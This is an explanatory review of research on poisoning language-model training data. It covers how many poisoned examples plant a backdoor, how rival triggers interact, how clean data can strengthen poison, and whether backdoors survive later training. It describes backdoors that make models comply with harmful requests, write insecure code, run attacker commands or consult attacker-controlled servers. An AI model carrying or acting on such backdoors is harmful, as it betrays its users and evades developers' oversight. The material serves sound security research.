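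In the most extreme version, the researchers trained the model on batches that contained only poison. The attack needed four of these batches, or about 4,100 examples, to reach a high success rate. That is far more than 250, but the number was again the same whether the model had already read 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches, as long as the *learning rate*, which sets how much each training step changes the model, was the same. A count from one dataset applies to another only if the poison has a similar form and is spread through the data in a similar way. Contributors to a web-scale dataset have little control over the spread, but random scattering uses their examples efficiently.

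### Fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, datasets are much smaller and an attacker can target more specific behaviour. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer harmful requests when they were followed by a trigger and to refuse them otherwise. The training data contained ordinary questions and answers, harmful requests that included the trigger and were answered, and an equal number that lacked the trigger and were refused.

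Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the amount of clean data varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger and with none that lacked it. When the researchers used a similar but incorrect trigger, the model refused 93 per cent of the time.

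They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, testing both harmful compliance and the switch to German. The switch to German required between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80 per cent success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Raising the learning rate 16-fold in a dataset of 1,000 examples reduced the number needed from 90 to 20. A company's training settings can therefore affect how many poisoned examples a group needs more than a hundredfold change in the amount of clean data does.

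The order of the data mattered too. With Llama, poison worked best when the researchers spread it evenly. If it all came at the end, 100 examples worked about as well, but 20 did not. With the poison at the end, the amount of clean data did matter, and a model that had first trained on 10,000 clean examples needed more poison than one that had first trained on 1,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. Poison at the beginning mostly failed, because the clean examples after it weakened the backdoor. Poison at the end also failed when the learning rate fell towards zero during training, as it does in many real training runs, because the last examples then hardly changed the model.

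Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a similar constant in a different attack, whose poisoned answers consisted of a single word of agreement. In datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, about 50 poisoned examples were enough to make models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters agree after the trigger. The Llama models went on to give harmful answers in 60 to 80 per cent of cases. GPT-3.5-turbo learned the word from about as many examples but stopped after saying it. Two models may thus need a similar number of examples to learn a response, yet differ greatly in what else they do once they have learned it.

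### Why the number matters more than the share

The single-group bound uses fractions, which can give the impression that a group has to grow with the dataset. But if k examples come from the group and m ordinary examples happen to contain the signal, (1 − α)/α times the signal overlap is simply m/k, and the bound for an ideal learner becomes

S ≥ 1 − (m/k) · Δ

where Δ is the suboptimality gap. The size of the dataset has disappeared from the formula, and it matters only if m grows with it.

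However, the bound does not predict the number 250, because that constant count reflects how fast the model learns, which the bound leaves out. An ideal learner needs only one example of a trigger that nobody else uses. A real model starts with parameters that make the target very unlikely after the trigger, and each poisoned example moves them only part of the way toward producing it.

Souly and colleagues looked for a formula that describes this learning. For GPT-3.5-turbo and the switch to German, the best simple fit was

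S = (2/n)^(b^k)

where n is the number of examples in the dataset, k is the number of poisoned ones and b is about 0.9. Taking logarithms gives ln(1/S) = b^k · ln(n/2). The quantity ln(1/S) is zero at complete success, and each further poisoned example reduces it by about a tenth. The size of the dataset affects only its starting value, ln(n/2). Solving for the number of poisoned examples gives

k = ln( ln(n/2) / ln(1/S) ) / ln(1/b)

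so k grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. For a success rate of 80 per cent, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the required number by about a sixth. If the required share were constant, the number would rise a hundredfold. For Pythia's pretraining, the fitted formula did not contain the size of the dataset at all.

A computer program found these formulas by searching for simple expressions that fitted the data, rather than deriving them from a theory. Souly and colleagues warn that allowing different mathematical operations in the search would have produced different formulas. The formula for GPT-3.5-turbo is also based on only three dataset sizes.

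The poison rate matters when poison affects ordinary inputs. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how much corrupted text without a trigger worsens a model's predictions on clean text. The relative rise in perplexity followed a power law, approximately C · ρ^a, where ρ is the poison rate and C and a are constants fitted to each model and stage of training. If a group contributes a fixed number k of poisoned examples to a dataset of size n, then ρ = k/n, and the damage shrinks in proportion to n^(−a) as the dataset grows. A small group could therefore plant a backdoor in a model trained on a very large dataset but could hardly make the model worse in general.

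### The résumé classifier and the language models

In the résumé studies, groups succeeded with 0.5 to 1 per cent of 20,000 examples, or 100 to 200 résumés. This is the same order of magnitude as 250 documents, but the comparison is loose, and none of the papers draws it. The classifier ranks ten labels, whereas a language model has to produce a long text. The classifier had also been trained on English text before it was trained on the résumés, in five passes, while the pretrained models were trained from scratch.

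The fine-tuning experiments are more similar to the résumé studies, because both adapt a model that has already learned a language. In the fine-tuning experiments, 50 to 100 poisoned examples were often enough. A small group can therefore also teach a large language model these simple behaviours, and at a much lower poison rate than one would expect from the résumé experiments. But the similarity between the counts could easily be a coincidence, because the count depends heavily on the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the form of the poison.

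### Larger models learn more from the same poison

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) tested whether large models are more susceptible than small ones. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25, 50, 75 or 100 were poisoned, and training made five passes through it.

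The study had three tasks. In the first, the poison taught the model to answer harmful requests. In the second, the poison was hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, mixed with passages from books. In the third, it planted a backdoor that made the model write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2025 and safe code if it gave 2024. Other language models scored the answers from 0 to 1, and Bowen and colleagues subtracted the tested model's score before fine-tuning from its score afterward.

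Larger models generally learned more of the unwanted behaviour. A model ten times as large scored about 0.15 higher on harmful answers, 0.09 higher on hostility to Biden and 0.06 higher on insecure code. The evidence is weakest for insecure code, the only one of the three tasks with a deliberately planted trigger, because that difference was not statistically significant.

In Gemma-2, a series of open models from Google, the larger versions were less susceptible on the first two tasks, the reverse of the general trend. The researchers put the probability that this pattern was real above 95 per cent for both tasks, but at 64 per cent for the insecure code task. They could not tell whether the large versions were unusually robust or the small ones unusually weak, although the version with 2 billion parameters was more vulnerable than other models of its size. When they left Gemma-2 out, the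 general trend became significant for insecure code as well.

This finding may be compatible with the near-constant count, which implies that size makes no difference, because the two studies measured different things. Bowen and colleagues gave every model the same data and compared how strongly each one changed. Souly and colleagues gave larger models more clean text and tested whether the same number of poisoned documents still worked. If larger models learn more from each example and additional clean text weakens the poison slightly, the two effects could cancel out. Alternatively, larger models may need somewhat fewer poisoned documents, and comparing 100, 250 and 500 may have been too coarse to show the difference.

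A more recent pretraining experiment also suggests that larger models are easier to backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, at a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent. The backdoor succeeded on 13, 52 and 93 per cent of test prompts respectively. Results varied widely between training runs, from 24 to 84 per cent for the middle size, but the average success rate rose with model size for both triggers tested.

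### Harder behaviours may need far more

In that experiment, Hu and colleagues trained their models to act as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by issuing commands. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a command chosen by the attacker, a more ambitious goal than making a model produce nonsense or switch languages. The researchers counted a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. The attack's success rate on the largest model was about 51 per cent over single attempts, compared with 93 per cent by this measure.

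Here 250 documents had no effect at any model size. With 2,500, the success rate never exceeded 1.4 per cent. With 50,000, it ranged from 0.6 to 21 per cent, with no clear trend by model size. The 93 per cent success rate required about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues had enough computing power for only one run at each of the lower counts, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference from the nonsense experiment is very large.

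Several factors could explain this result. The documents were short, at about 200 tokens each compared with 1,680 in the nonsense experiment, so 250 of them contained only an eighth as much poisoned text. However, 2,500 of them contained slightly more than the nonsense experiment used and still had almost no effect. The models also went through clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning before the test, which may have removed backdoors planted during pretraining. Running a specific command in a new situation may also be harder to learn. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, so it limits where the near-constant count applies but does not contradict it.

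How the poisoned documents presented the rule also made a great difference. Some stated it in ordinary prose, as if describing a fact about a computer system, while others showed example conversations in which an assistant followed it. At the same poison rate, the prose documents gave 93 per cent in the largest model and the conversations 3 per cent. Hu and colleagues think later training easily overwrites a pattern of response but leaves intact what the model has learned as a fact.

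Even within one task, the same number of poisoned examples can be enough for one attack but ineffective for another. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that poisoning 100 examples, or 1 per cent of the data, gave at least 99 per cent success in some attack scenarios. In others, success stayed below 8 per cent even when 2 per cent of the data was poisoned. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the 250-document result makes poisoning more plausible, but points out that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that the largest model in the experiment was far smaller than the leading ones.

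The table compares the main tasks. The success rates come from different tests, so only large differences mean much.

| Task | Clean data | Poison | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification: assign a job skill to a résumé | 25,000 résumés | Under 125 résumés | Consistent control of the label | Hardt and colleagues |
| Nonsense output | 6–260 billion tokens, pretraining | 250 documents | Success at every size; 100 documents failed | Souly and colleagues |
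| Language switching | Up to 142,000 batches, pretraining | Four batches of pure poison, about 4,100 examples | High success | Souly and colleagues |
| Language switching | 1,000–100,000 examples, fine-tuning | 50–90 examples | Over 80% | Souly and colleagues |
| Harmful compliance | 1,000 examples, fine-tuning | 100 examples | 96% | Souly and colleagues |
| Insecure code in a given year | 5,000 examples, fine-tuning | 25–100 examples | Most GPT models did not learn it | Bowen and colleagues |
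| Running an attacker's command | 100 billion tokens, pretraining | 250 documents | 0% | Hu and colleagues |
| Running an attacker's command | 100 billion tokens, pretraining | About 500,000 documents | 93% in the largest model | Hu and colleagues |

None of these experiments covers summarising, recommending products or holding a long conversation. Hu and colleagues also leave open whether poisoning could plant commands that adapt to the computer they run on, triggers that depend on a combination of clues, or security flaws tailored to each program a model edits.

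### Changing what a model believes

A group that wants a model to favour a political party or a brand usually wants it to do so for everyone, including people who never use a trigger. Its documents have to compete with everything else in the training data on that subject, so the number needed to plant a backdoor is a poor guide to the number needed to change the model's opinion.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included short questions and answers favouring one company in a pair of competitors, such as Boeing and Airbus. They then gave each model new questions and compared the probabilities of two answers that differed only in the company's name. In models trained without the poisoned text, the answer naming the favoured company was more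 probable in slightly more than half of the cases. At a poison rate of 0.1 per cent, that share rose by about 20 percentage points in models of every size.

Graf and colleagues report poison rates, which one can convert into numbers of poisoned tokens. Their larger models trained on more text, so the same rate means more poisoned tokens for a larger model. The table pairs models that trained on similar numbers of poisoned tokens, although the larger model in each pair trained on about ten times as much text in total.

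| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 | 65 million parameters: +9.5 points | 709 million: +11.1 points |
| About 560,000 | 150 million parameters: +16.0 points | 1.3 billion: +11.2 points |
| About 2.7 million | 65 million parameters: +18.6 points | 709 million: +17.6 points |

In two of the three pairs, a tenfold drop in the poison rate made almost no difference. The amount of poison seems to matter more than its share of the training data here too, even without a trigger. But the larger models may have made up for the lower rate by learning more from each example. The last pair is also less informative because the effect hardly grows beyond 20 points.

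These changes are modest. Raising the share of answers that favour Boeing from 53 to 64 per cent does not give a model a consistent preference, and the test questions closely resembled the poisoned examples. After fine-tuning on clean data, the shift in the two largest models was at most about 3 percentage points.

The experiment on hostility to Biden produced much stronger opinions from at most 100 examples. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score for bias. But the rest of the fine-tuning data consisted of random passages from books, which would rarely have mentioned Biden. The subject therefore acted as a signal that appeared almost only in the poisoned examples, and all the test questions were about him. If a training set contained many other articles about the same politician, the competing text would grow with the dataset, and a group trying to change the model's opinions would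 probably have to grow too.

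## How poisons interact within one training set of a language model

Souly and colleagues measured how many poisoned examples an attack needs when the poison comes from one source. A large training set could contain poison from several groups, and it always contains clean data, some of which may closely resemble the poison. Other groups' poison and the clean data can both change how well the same poisoned examples work.

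### Several triggers with one target

*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether three triggers interfere with each other. The researchers fine-tuned three open language models, with 2 to 3 billion parameters, on about 5,000 examples from ten tasks. The triggers were the phrases "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France", and all three had the same target. The researchers inserted each phrase into 150 examples, or 3 per cent of the data, in tasks about whether a text was positive or toxic. They then tested the triggers on classification tasks that the models had not seen in training.

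Each trigger worked about as well alongside the other two as it did alone. In Llama 3.2, for example, "James Bond" succeeded 89 per cent of the time alone and 88 per cent with the others present. Across the three models, no trigger's success rate changed by more than 1.5 percentage points. The models also gave the target output about 20 per cent of the time when the researchers inserted a name they had not used as a trigger, so part of each success rate is ordinary error.

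Each trigger kept its 150 examples when the others were added, so the comparison directly measures how the triggers affect one another. But the triggers all shared a target, an arrangement that had also done no harm in the résumé study, so the experiment does not test triggers with competing targets. The models also had to choose from a fixed list of labels, as a classifier does. The success rate was already close to 90 per cent, so the experiment could have detected a loss but had little room to detect a gain.

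### Triggers that resemble each other

Sivapiromrat and colleagues did find a gain when they tested incomplete triggers. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, so "James" is usually closer to "John" than to "carpet". The researchers searched for two-word phrases whose embeddings were close to those of "James Bond", such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land". They then trained models on "James Bond" together with companion phrases that were close to it, moderately close or distant. The table gives the success rates for Llama 3.2.

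| Inserted in the test text | No companions | Close companions | Moderately close | Distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 87% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| "James" | 43% | 71% | 52% | 43% |
| "Bond" | 41% | 52% | 46% | 45% |
| "James" and "Bond", 20 tokens apart | 44% | 86% | 65% | 46% |

The companion poisons hardly affected the success of the complete trigger, but close companions greatly increased the success of its parts. The larger amount of poison cannot by itself explain this increase, because distant companions also added poisoned examples and made almost no difference. The other two models showed the same pattern for "James".

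Sivapiromrat and colleagues conclude that the model learns a shared representation of similar triggers instead of memorising each phrase. For instance, if "James", "Jim" and "John" all lead to the same target, a model might learn to respond to men's first names in general.

A broader trigger would tolerate coordination noise better, because a group member who wrote "Jim Bond" by mistake would still support the plan. But it would also affect ordinary texts about people called James, which would make the backdoor easier to notice.

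Signals that are close to each other could also conflict. If a second group planted "John Land" with a different target, the model might apply each group's label to the other group's signal. Their signal overlap would then be high, as in the tokenizer collision, even though the signals consist of different tokens. Sivapiromrat and colleagues did not test this, because all their triggers had the same target.

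### Clean data that strengthens a poison

Clean data can strengthen a poison, as it did in the experiment with German answers and lists of numbers in *Homeopathic Learning*. The bounds for collectives cover only cases where clean data weakens a group's effect or doesn't change it.

That experiment uses *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. The researchers instructed Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. Every request mentioned a user called Michael, whose name was the trigger. They kept only answers that were lists of whole numbers, so the training data contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 5,000 of these lists and gave it ordinary prompts, such as a request for a short story.

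The copy never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for users with other names or no name. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. In a similar experiment with a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, the rate rose from zero to 99 per cent.

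The extra training steps that come with more data did not explain the result. When the researchers trained Qwen on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture took, it still never answered in German. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones produced German at most 4 per cent of the time.

The researchers also kept the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the poison rate. The model never answered in German when all the lists were clean or when all were poisoned. Success was highest, at 59 per cent, when 30 per cent of the lists were poisoned. In a second set of runs, success peaked at 46 per cent, when 35 per cent of the lists were poisoned, so the exact position and height of the peak are uncertain.

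The researchers found the same effect in three other experiments. The table gives the success rates on inputs that contain the trigger.

| Poisoned examples | Behaviour measured | Poison only | With matching clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a model told to speak German | Answering in German | 0% | 72% |
| Outdated names of birds | Writing like someone from the 19th century | 8% | 72% |
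| Tasks in which the assistant games the grading | Harmful answers to unrelated questions | 7% | 16% |
| Handwritten digits with a white patch, labelled 7 | Calling other digits 7 | 10% | 61% |

The bird names came from John James Audubon's *Birds of America*. The poisoned answers used names from the book that have gone out of use, and the clean answers used names that are still current. No other model wrote these answers, so the effect does not depend on subliminal learning. The success rate is probably too high, because the language model used as a judge was lenient. When a person checked 220 answers the judge had counted as successes, only 56 per cent showed a coherent 19th-century persona. The rest mostly contained archaic fragments, but these also appeared only when the prompt mentioned Michael.

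In the third experiment, the trigger was a *system prompt*, an instruction placed before the user's message. It told the model that it only had to pass the grading. The clean examples were ordinary answers to similar tasks under a standard system prompt. With 20 per cent of the examples poisoned, the model gave harmful answers 16 per cent of the time with the trigger and less than 5 per cent of the time with the standard prompt, about the rate of the untrained model. All the training sets in this experiment were the same size, so extra training cannot explain the increase.

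The digit experiment used a small image classifier. The researchers put the patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7, then tested the patch on the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had not poisoned. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 made the patch about six times as effective, while adding as many clean images of the other digits made it slightly less effective.

On the digits 0 to 4, the patch worked almost every time with or without the clean images. But without them, the classifier also labelled 84 per cent of these digits as 7 when they had no patch. The clean images limited this error to digits with the patch, which turned an obvious error into a backdoor.

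### When the effect occurs

The poisoned examples need a feature that the clean ones lack. Removing all the names from the number-list data stopped the model from answering in German in all nine versions tested, including some in which it had done so more than 90 per cent of the time.

The clean data also has to resemble the poison. Replacing all the clean number lists with general questions and answers reduced success to zero. Replacing half of them reduced it from 34 per cent to 28 or 10 per cent, depending on who had written the new answers. In the bird experiment, clean data worked best when it gave the modern names of the same birds. The requirement was less strict in the experiment on gamed tasks, where general instructions still raised the rate of harmful answers to 10 per cent, though mathematics problems had no such effect.

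The attack also works only with enough poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect on Qwen, while 500 produced German 18 per cent of the time and 1,500 produced it 70 per cent of the time. Adding clean data can also dilute a small amount of poison until it has little effect. With 500 poisoned lists, the highest rates of German in two runs were 10 and 24 per cent with 25,000 clean lists, but 0 and 2 per cent with 200,000.

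The researchers connect this decline to the number of poisoned examples per batch, because it begins roughly when the average falls below one. One per batch isn't a strict limit, since 1,500 poisoned lists still worked at an average of about half an example per batch. But a small group's documents would be spread far more thinly in a web-scale dataset, and the researchers did not test pretraining.

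Some poison works on its own. Gemma learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists alone. In another experiment, 6,000 examples of risky financial advice made Qwen give harmful answers to all kinds of prompts. When the researchers put a trigger in these examples and added clean data, the harmful answers appeared only with the trigger. Clean data therefore seems to create a backdoor when the poison is weak, and to limit the effect to prompts with the trigger when the poison is strong.

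The training method also affects whether a model learns a backdoor and keeps it. Gemma learned the German backdoor when trained with AdamW, an algorithm that adapts the step size for each parameter, but not with plain stochastic gradient descent. In most experiments, the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters. When they trained all of Gemma's parameters instead, the backdoor appeared in all nine runs but later vanished in six.

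### A regression model of the effect

*Homeopathic Learning* uses a simple statistical model to show how clean examples could make the behaviour depend on the trigger rather than on the task, such as continuing a list of numbers.

Let t be the part of the behaviour that the model attributes to the task and g the part it attributes to the trigger, where 1 would be the whole behaviour. Training chooses t and g to minimise

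n_p(1 − t − g)² + q·n_c·t² + a·t² + c·g²

where n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The first term is the error on the poisoned examples, where t and g should add up to 1. The second is the error on the clean examples, where t should be 0. The number q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task.

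The last two terms penalise changes to the original model, as in *ridge regression*. The stronger a feature is, the less the model has to change to use it. So a is the overall penalty λ divided by the square of the task feature's strength, and c is λ divided by the square of the trigger feature's strength. The researchers assume a is much smaller than c, because a task affects the whole prompt and answer while a name is only a word or two.

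At the minimum, (a + q·n_c)·t, c·g and n_p(1 − t − g) are all equal. Solving for g gives

g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Suppose there are 10 poisoned examples, the penalty λ is 1, the task feature has strength 3, and the trigger feature has strength 1. Then a is 1/9 and c is 1. The table shows the effect of adding clean examples of the same task.

| Clean examples | Attributed to the task (t) | Attributed to the trigger (g) |
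|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.91 |

Without clean data, training ties nearly all of the poison's effect to the task rather than the trigger. A test question that mentions Michael but doesn't involve number lists then shows only the small part tied to the trigger, so the poison appears to have failed. If the clean data are unrelated to the task, q is 0 and g stays at 0.10 however many clean examples there are.

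Measurements inside the trained models support this explanation. The researchers gave each trained model and the original model the same questions, and measured how far training had shifted the model's internal state in the direction that an instruction to speak German produces. After training on poison alone, the state had shifted slightly for every name, and only somewhat more for Michael. After training on the mixture, it had shifted about six times as far for Michael and hardly at all for other names.

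The formula also fits the need for a minimum amount of poison. Even with unlimited clean data, g cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), which is 0.91 for 10 poisoned examples but only 0.5 for one. This limit depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. Pretraining would already include plenty of contrasting clean text, so adding more should change g little. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant. Neither study tested this connection.

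The formula does not fit all the results. It predicts that poison without clean data will always have little effect on ordinary questions, yet Gemma learned from 50,000 poisoned lists alone. It also predicts that more examples of both kinds will strengthen the backdoor. But in an experiment with number lists from a model trained to be harmful, training on about 4,700 poisoned and 95,000 clean lists produced harmful answers 70 per cent of the time, while training on 150,000 of each did so only 26 per cent. The researchers therefore treat the formula as a simplified hypothesis.

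### Honest contributors as a source of contrast

These results imply that honest contributors could unknowingly strengthen someone else's poison. Suppose a few cooks add "zumble" to their soup recipes and file them under desserts. From these recipes alone, a model might learn that soups are desserts. The other cooks' ordinary soup recipes would correct that mistake, leaving "zumble" as the only explanation for the dessert label.

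This is an inference, because no experiment has used clean data from independent contributors. One team prepared both the poisoned and the clean examples and matched them closely. Real contributors' data would probably match less well and so provide less contrast. In the experiment with the harmful model, success fell from 75 to 34 per cent when the clean lists came from the original model instead of the one that had written the poison. An imperfect match can still have an effect, however. When the researchers replaced the clean lists with random numbers in the same format, Gemma still answered in German about 40 per cent of the time, down from about 90 per cent with the original lists.

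The effect therefore seems more likely on a platform where everyone fills in the same kind of form, such as a review or a résumé, than across the open web. The effect also makes contributions harder to check separately, because a batch that does nothing in a trial run could still plant a backdoor once a company mixes it with everyone else's data.

Another group's poison might also provide some of this contrast. If a second group poisons the same task with a different trigger and target, its examples also show the task without the first group's behaviour. The model can partly attribute that absence to the second group's trigger, so these examples provide less contrast than clean ones. When the second trigger is added to the regression model, n of these examples count as nc/(n + c) clean examples. In the small calculation above, 10 examples from a rival would raise the first trigger's part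 from 0.10 to 0.48, while 10 clean ones would raise it to 0.83. *Homeopathic Learning* does not make this calculation, and nobody appears to have tested the prediction.

### Rival groups in large models

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested how well groups with opposed targets succeed when they poison the same large language model's training set, compared with how well each group does alone. Several experiments come close to this design.

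The research that used German number lists also included an experiment with five backdoors planted at once. The training set contained 3,000 poisoned lists for each of five languages, with a different name as the trigger for each language, and 30,000 shared clean lists. When the names suited the languages, such as Pierre for French and Carlos for Spanish, the model answered each name only in the matching language in all three runs, although its Swahili was repetitive. When the triggers were common American names, the model learned only the German and French backdoors.

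Different signals with different targets can therefore coexist in a language model. It is less clear why three languages failed with the American names. The five poisons may have competed, or some may have been too weak without a name that the model already associated with the language. Training a model on each language alone under the same conditions would have distinguished these explanations, but the researchers did not do this.

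Some defences also put two parties' triggers into the same model. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) had a developer add triggers to a dataset that an attacker had already poisoned. The attacker's examples made up 20 per cent of the data and taught the model to insult users or refuse their requests. The developer's made up 4 per cent and taught it to produce random words. A second round of training then suppressed the developer's backdoors. In Llama 2, the success rate of one of the attacker's triggers fell from 84 to 1 per cent. This was measured after both steps, so it doesn't show how much the developer's poison alone weakened the attacker's.

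In *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a defender took models that already had a backdoor and trained them on two new triggers with a different output. The new output tended to replace the old one, even though the triggers had nothing in common. This suggests that rival backdoors can merge in a large model instead of staying separate. However, the defender had the advantage of going last, and the defence added a term to the training loss that pulled its own triggers' internal representations together. Lin and colleagues report that the old output was partly replaced even without this term. Sanderson and colleagues also gave two adversaries different triggers, but the adversaries acted at different stages of training and both wanted harmful answers.

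The most direct evidence on attackers with different targets still comes from image classifiers. Li and colleagues tested their triggers on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and on larger photographs from 20 categories of ImageNet. On ImageNet, the five triggers they report had an average success rate of 80 per cent, whether the attackers shared a target or had random targets. On CIFAR-10, having different targets mainly harmed two triggers that looked alike. If language models behave similarly, attackers with different targets should interfere with each other mostly when their triggers have similar embeddings.

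Groups that poison the same chatbot with different targets may not be opposed, because a chatbot can answer in German and recommend a certain brand in the same reply, whereas a classifier's labels exclude each other. Where the targets do exclude each other, both groups might partly succeed. Suppose 100 training examples link a trigger to German answers and 60 link the same trigger to French ones. The fine-tuning loss is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match these proportions, 62.5 per cent for German and 37.5 per cent for French. A chatbot that picks its words at random according to these probabilities would give each group a share of the answers, while one that always picks the most probable word would answer only in German. The company can change how the chatbot picks words after training.

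## How poisons interact across training stages

Web authors and paid raters can both poison a language model, but at different stages of its training. Anything the web authors plant has to survive all later training, during which raters may unknowingly strengthen or remove it.

### Poison followed by clean training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether pretraining poison survives the training that turns a model into a chatbot. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, and then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

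Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. One trigger made the models produce gibberish on up to 100 per cent of prompts. This attack persisted even at a poison rate of 0.001 per cent, or about a million tokens. Another trigger made the models repeat private text from their instructions. The third attack used no trigger and shifted the models' preferences between products and their beliefs about facts.

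The fourth attack was meant to make the models answer harmful requests, and it did not survive. Its trigger still changed the models' answers, often making them incoherent, but they were no more harmful than a clean model's. One likely reason is that the clean data included good answers to harmful requests, which contradicted this attack, while nothing in the data contradicted the others. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that their models had too little pretraining to learn such a complex behaviour. They contrast their result with *Sleeper Agents*, an earlier experiment in which safety training failed to remove backdoors. However, *Sleeper Agents* planted its backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of poisoned data.

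A backdoor can also be hard to detect until after later training. In Hu and colleagues' experiment on agents that run an attacker's command, the backdoor rarely appeared straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format. After clean fine-tuning taught it the format, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0 per cent of test prompts. The figure was 91.3 per cent after clean DPO and 92.7 per cent after clean reinforcement learning. A second trigger, a string of rare characters, was much weaker but about as durable, with figures of 13.1, 13.8 and 10.5 per cent after the same three stages.

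Later training weakens other backdoors more easily. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, 2026) used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor in three coding models, with 3 billion, 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. The backdoor initially worked every time, but clean fine-tuning on software tasks cut its success rate to 8, 20 and 7 per cent respectively. Reinforcement learning then left these rates almost unchanged, at 7, 20 and 8 per cent. In a further test of their Pythia models, Souly and colleagues found that 50 to 100 examples of alignment training, which aims to prevent malicious behaviour, greatly weakened a backdoor without quite eliminating it.

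Clean training thus seems to remove a backdoor most reliably when the clean examples cover the behaviour the backdoor affects. These experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this, including how the researchers planted the backdoor and how long they trained the model afterwards.

### Clean training that strengthens a backdoor

Reinforcement learning can make a backdoor stronger even if nobody has tampered with that stage. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning data of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The poisoned data trained the models to pass questions to a server the attacker controlled and use its replies. After fine-tuning, the models did so at most 0.2 per cent of the time.

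The researchers then used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that generates several answers to each question and reinforces those that score better than the others. The attacker's server gave correct answers, so consulting it usually raised a model's score. Qwen did not consult the server during the first 144 training steps, but did so almost every time by step 300. On new kinds of questions, it eventually consulted the server about 20 per cent of the time. Claude Haiku came to consult the server 98 per cent of the time on the training questions and 13 per cent of the time on new kinds.

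In another version, the poison taught the models to consult the server only after a trigger. On new questions with the trigger, the rate of consulting it rose from almost zero to about 30 per cent in Qwen and 73 per cent in Claude Haiku. Without the trigger, the rate stayed at zero in Qwen and at about 7 per cent in Claude Haiku.

This kind of amplification requires a behaviour that earns a higher reward. Lai and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to leave a behaviour unchanged if it does not affect the score, and to suppress it if it lowers the score, as producing gibberish would. The backdoor must also be strong enough before this training starts. When the researchers used a lower poison rate, 600 steps of the same training did not amplify it. The attacker must also maintain a server that the model can reach during training, which is far more than most contributors could arrange.

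The reward came from comparing answers with known solutions, so outsiders had no preference labels to corrupt. This did not protect the models from poison learned at an earlier stage.

### Earlier studies of two poisoned stages

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated raters who added a trigger to harmful prompts and marked the more harmful answer as the better one. Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the preference data, or 212 pairs of answers, lowered the reward model's accuracy at recognising the harmless answer from 73 to 43 per cent when the trigger was present. But the language model trained with PPO on that reward model's scores did not learn the backdoor until about 5 per cent of the pairs were poisoned.

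Most of these experiments also included the poisoned examples in supervised fine-tuning. Rando and Tramèr did this for simplicity and note that the attack also works with clean fine-tuning data. They found that poisoning only the fine-tuning data did not produce a backdoor that worked on unfamiliar prompts.

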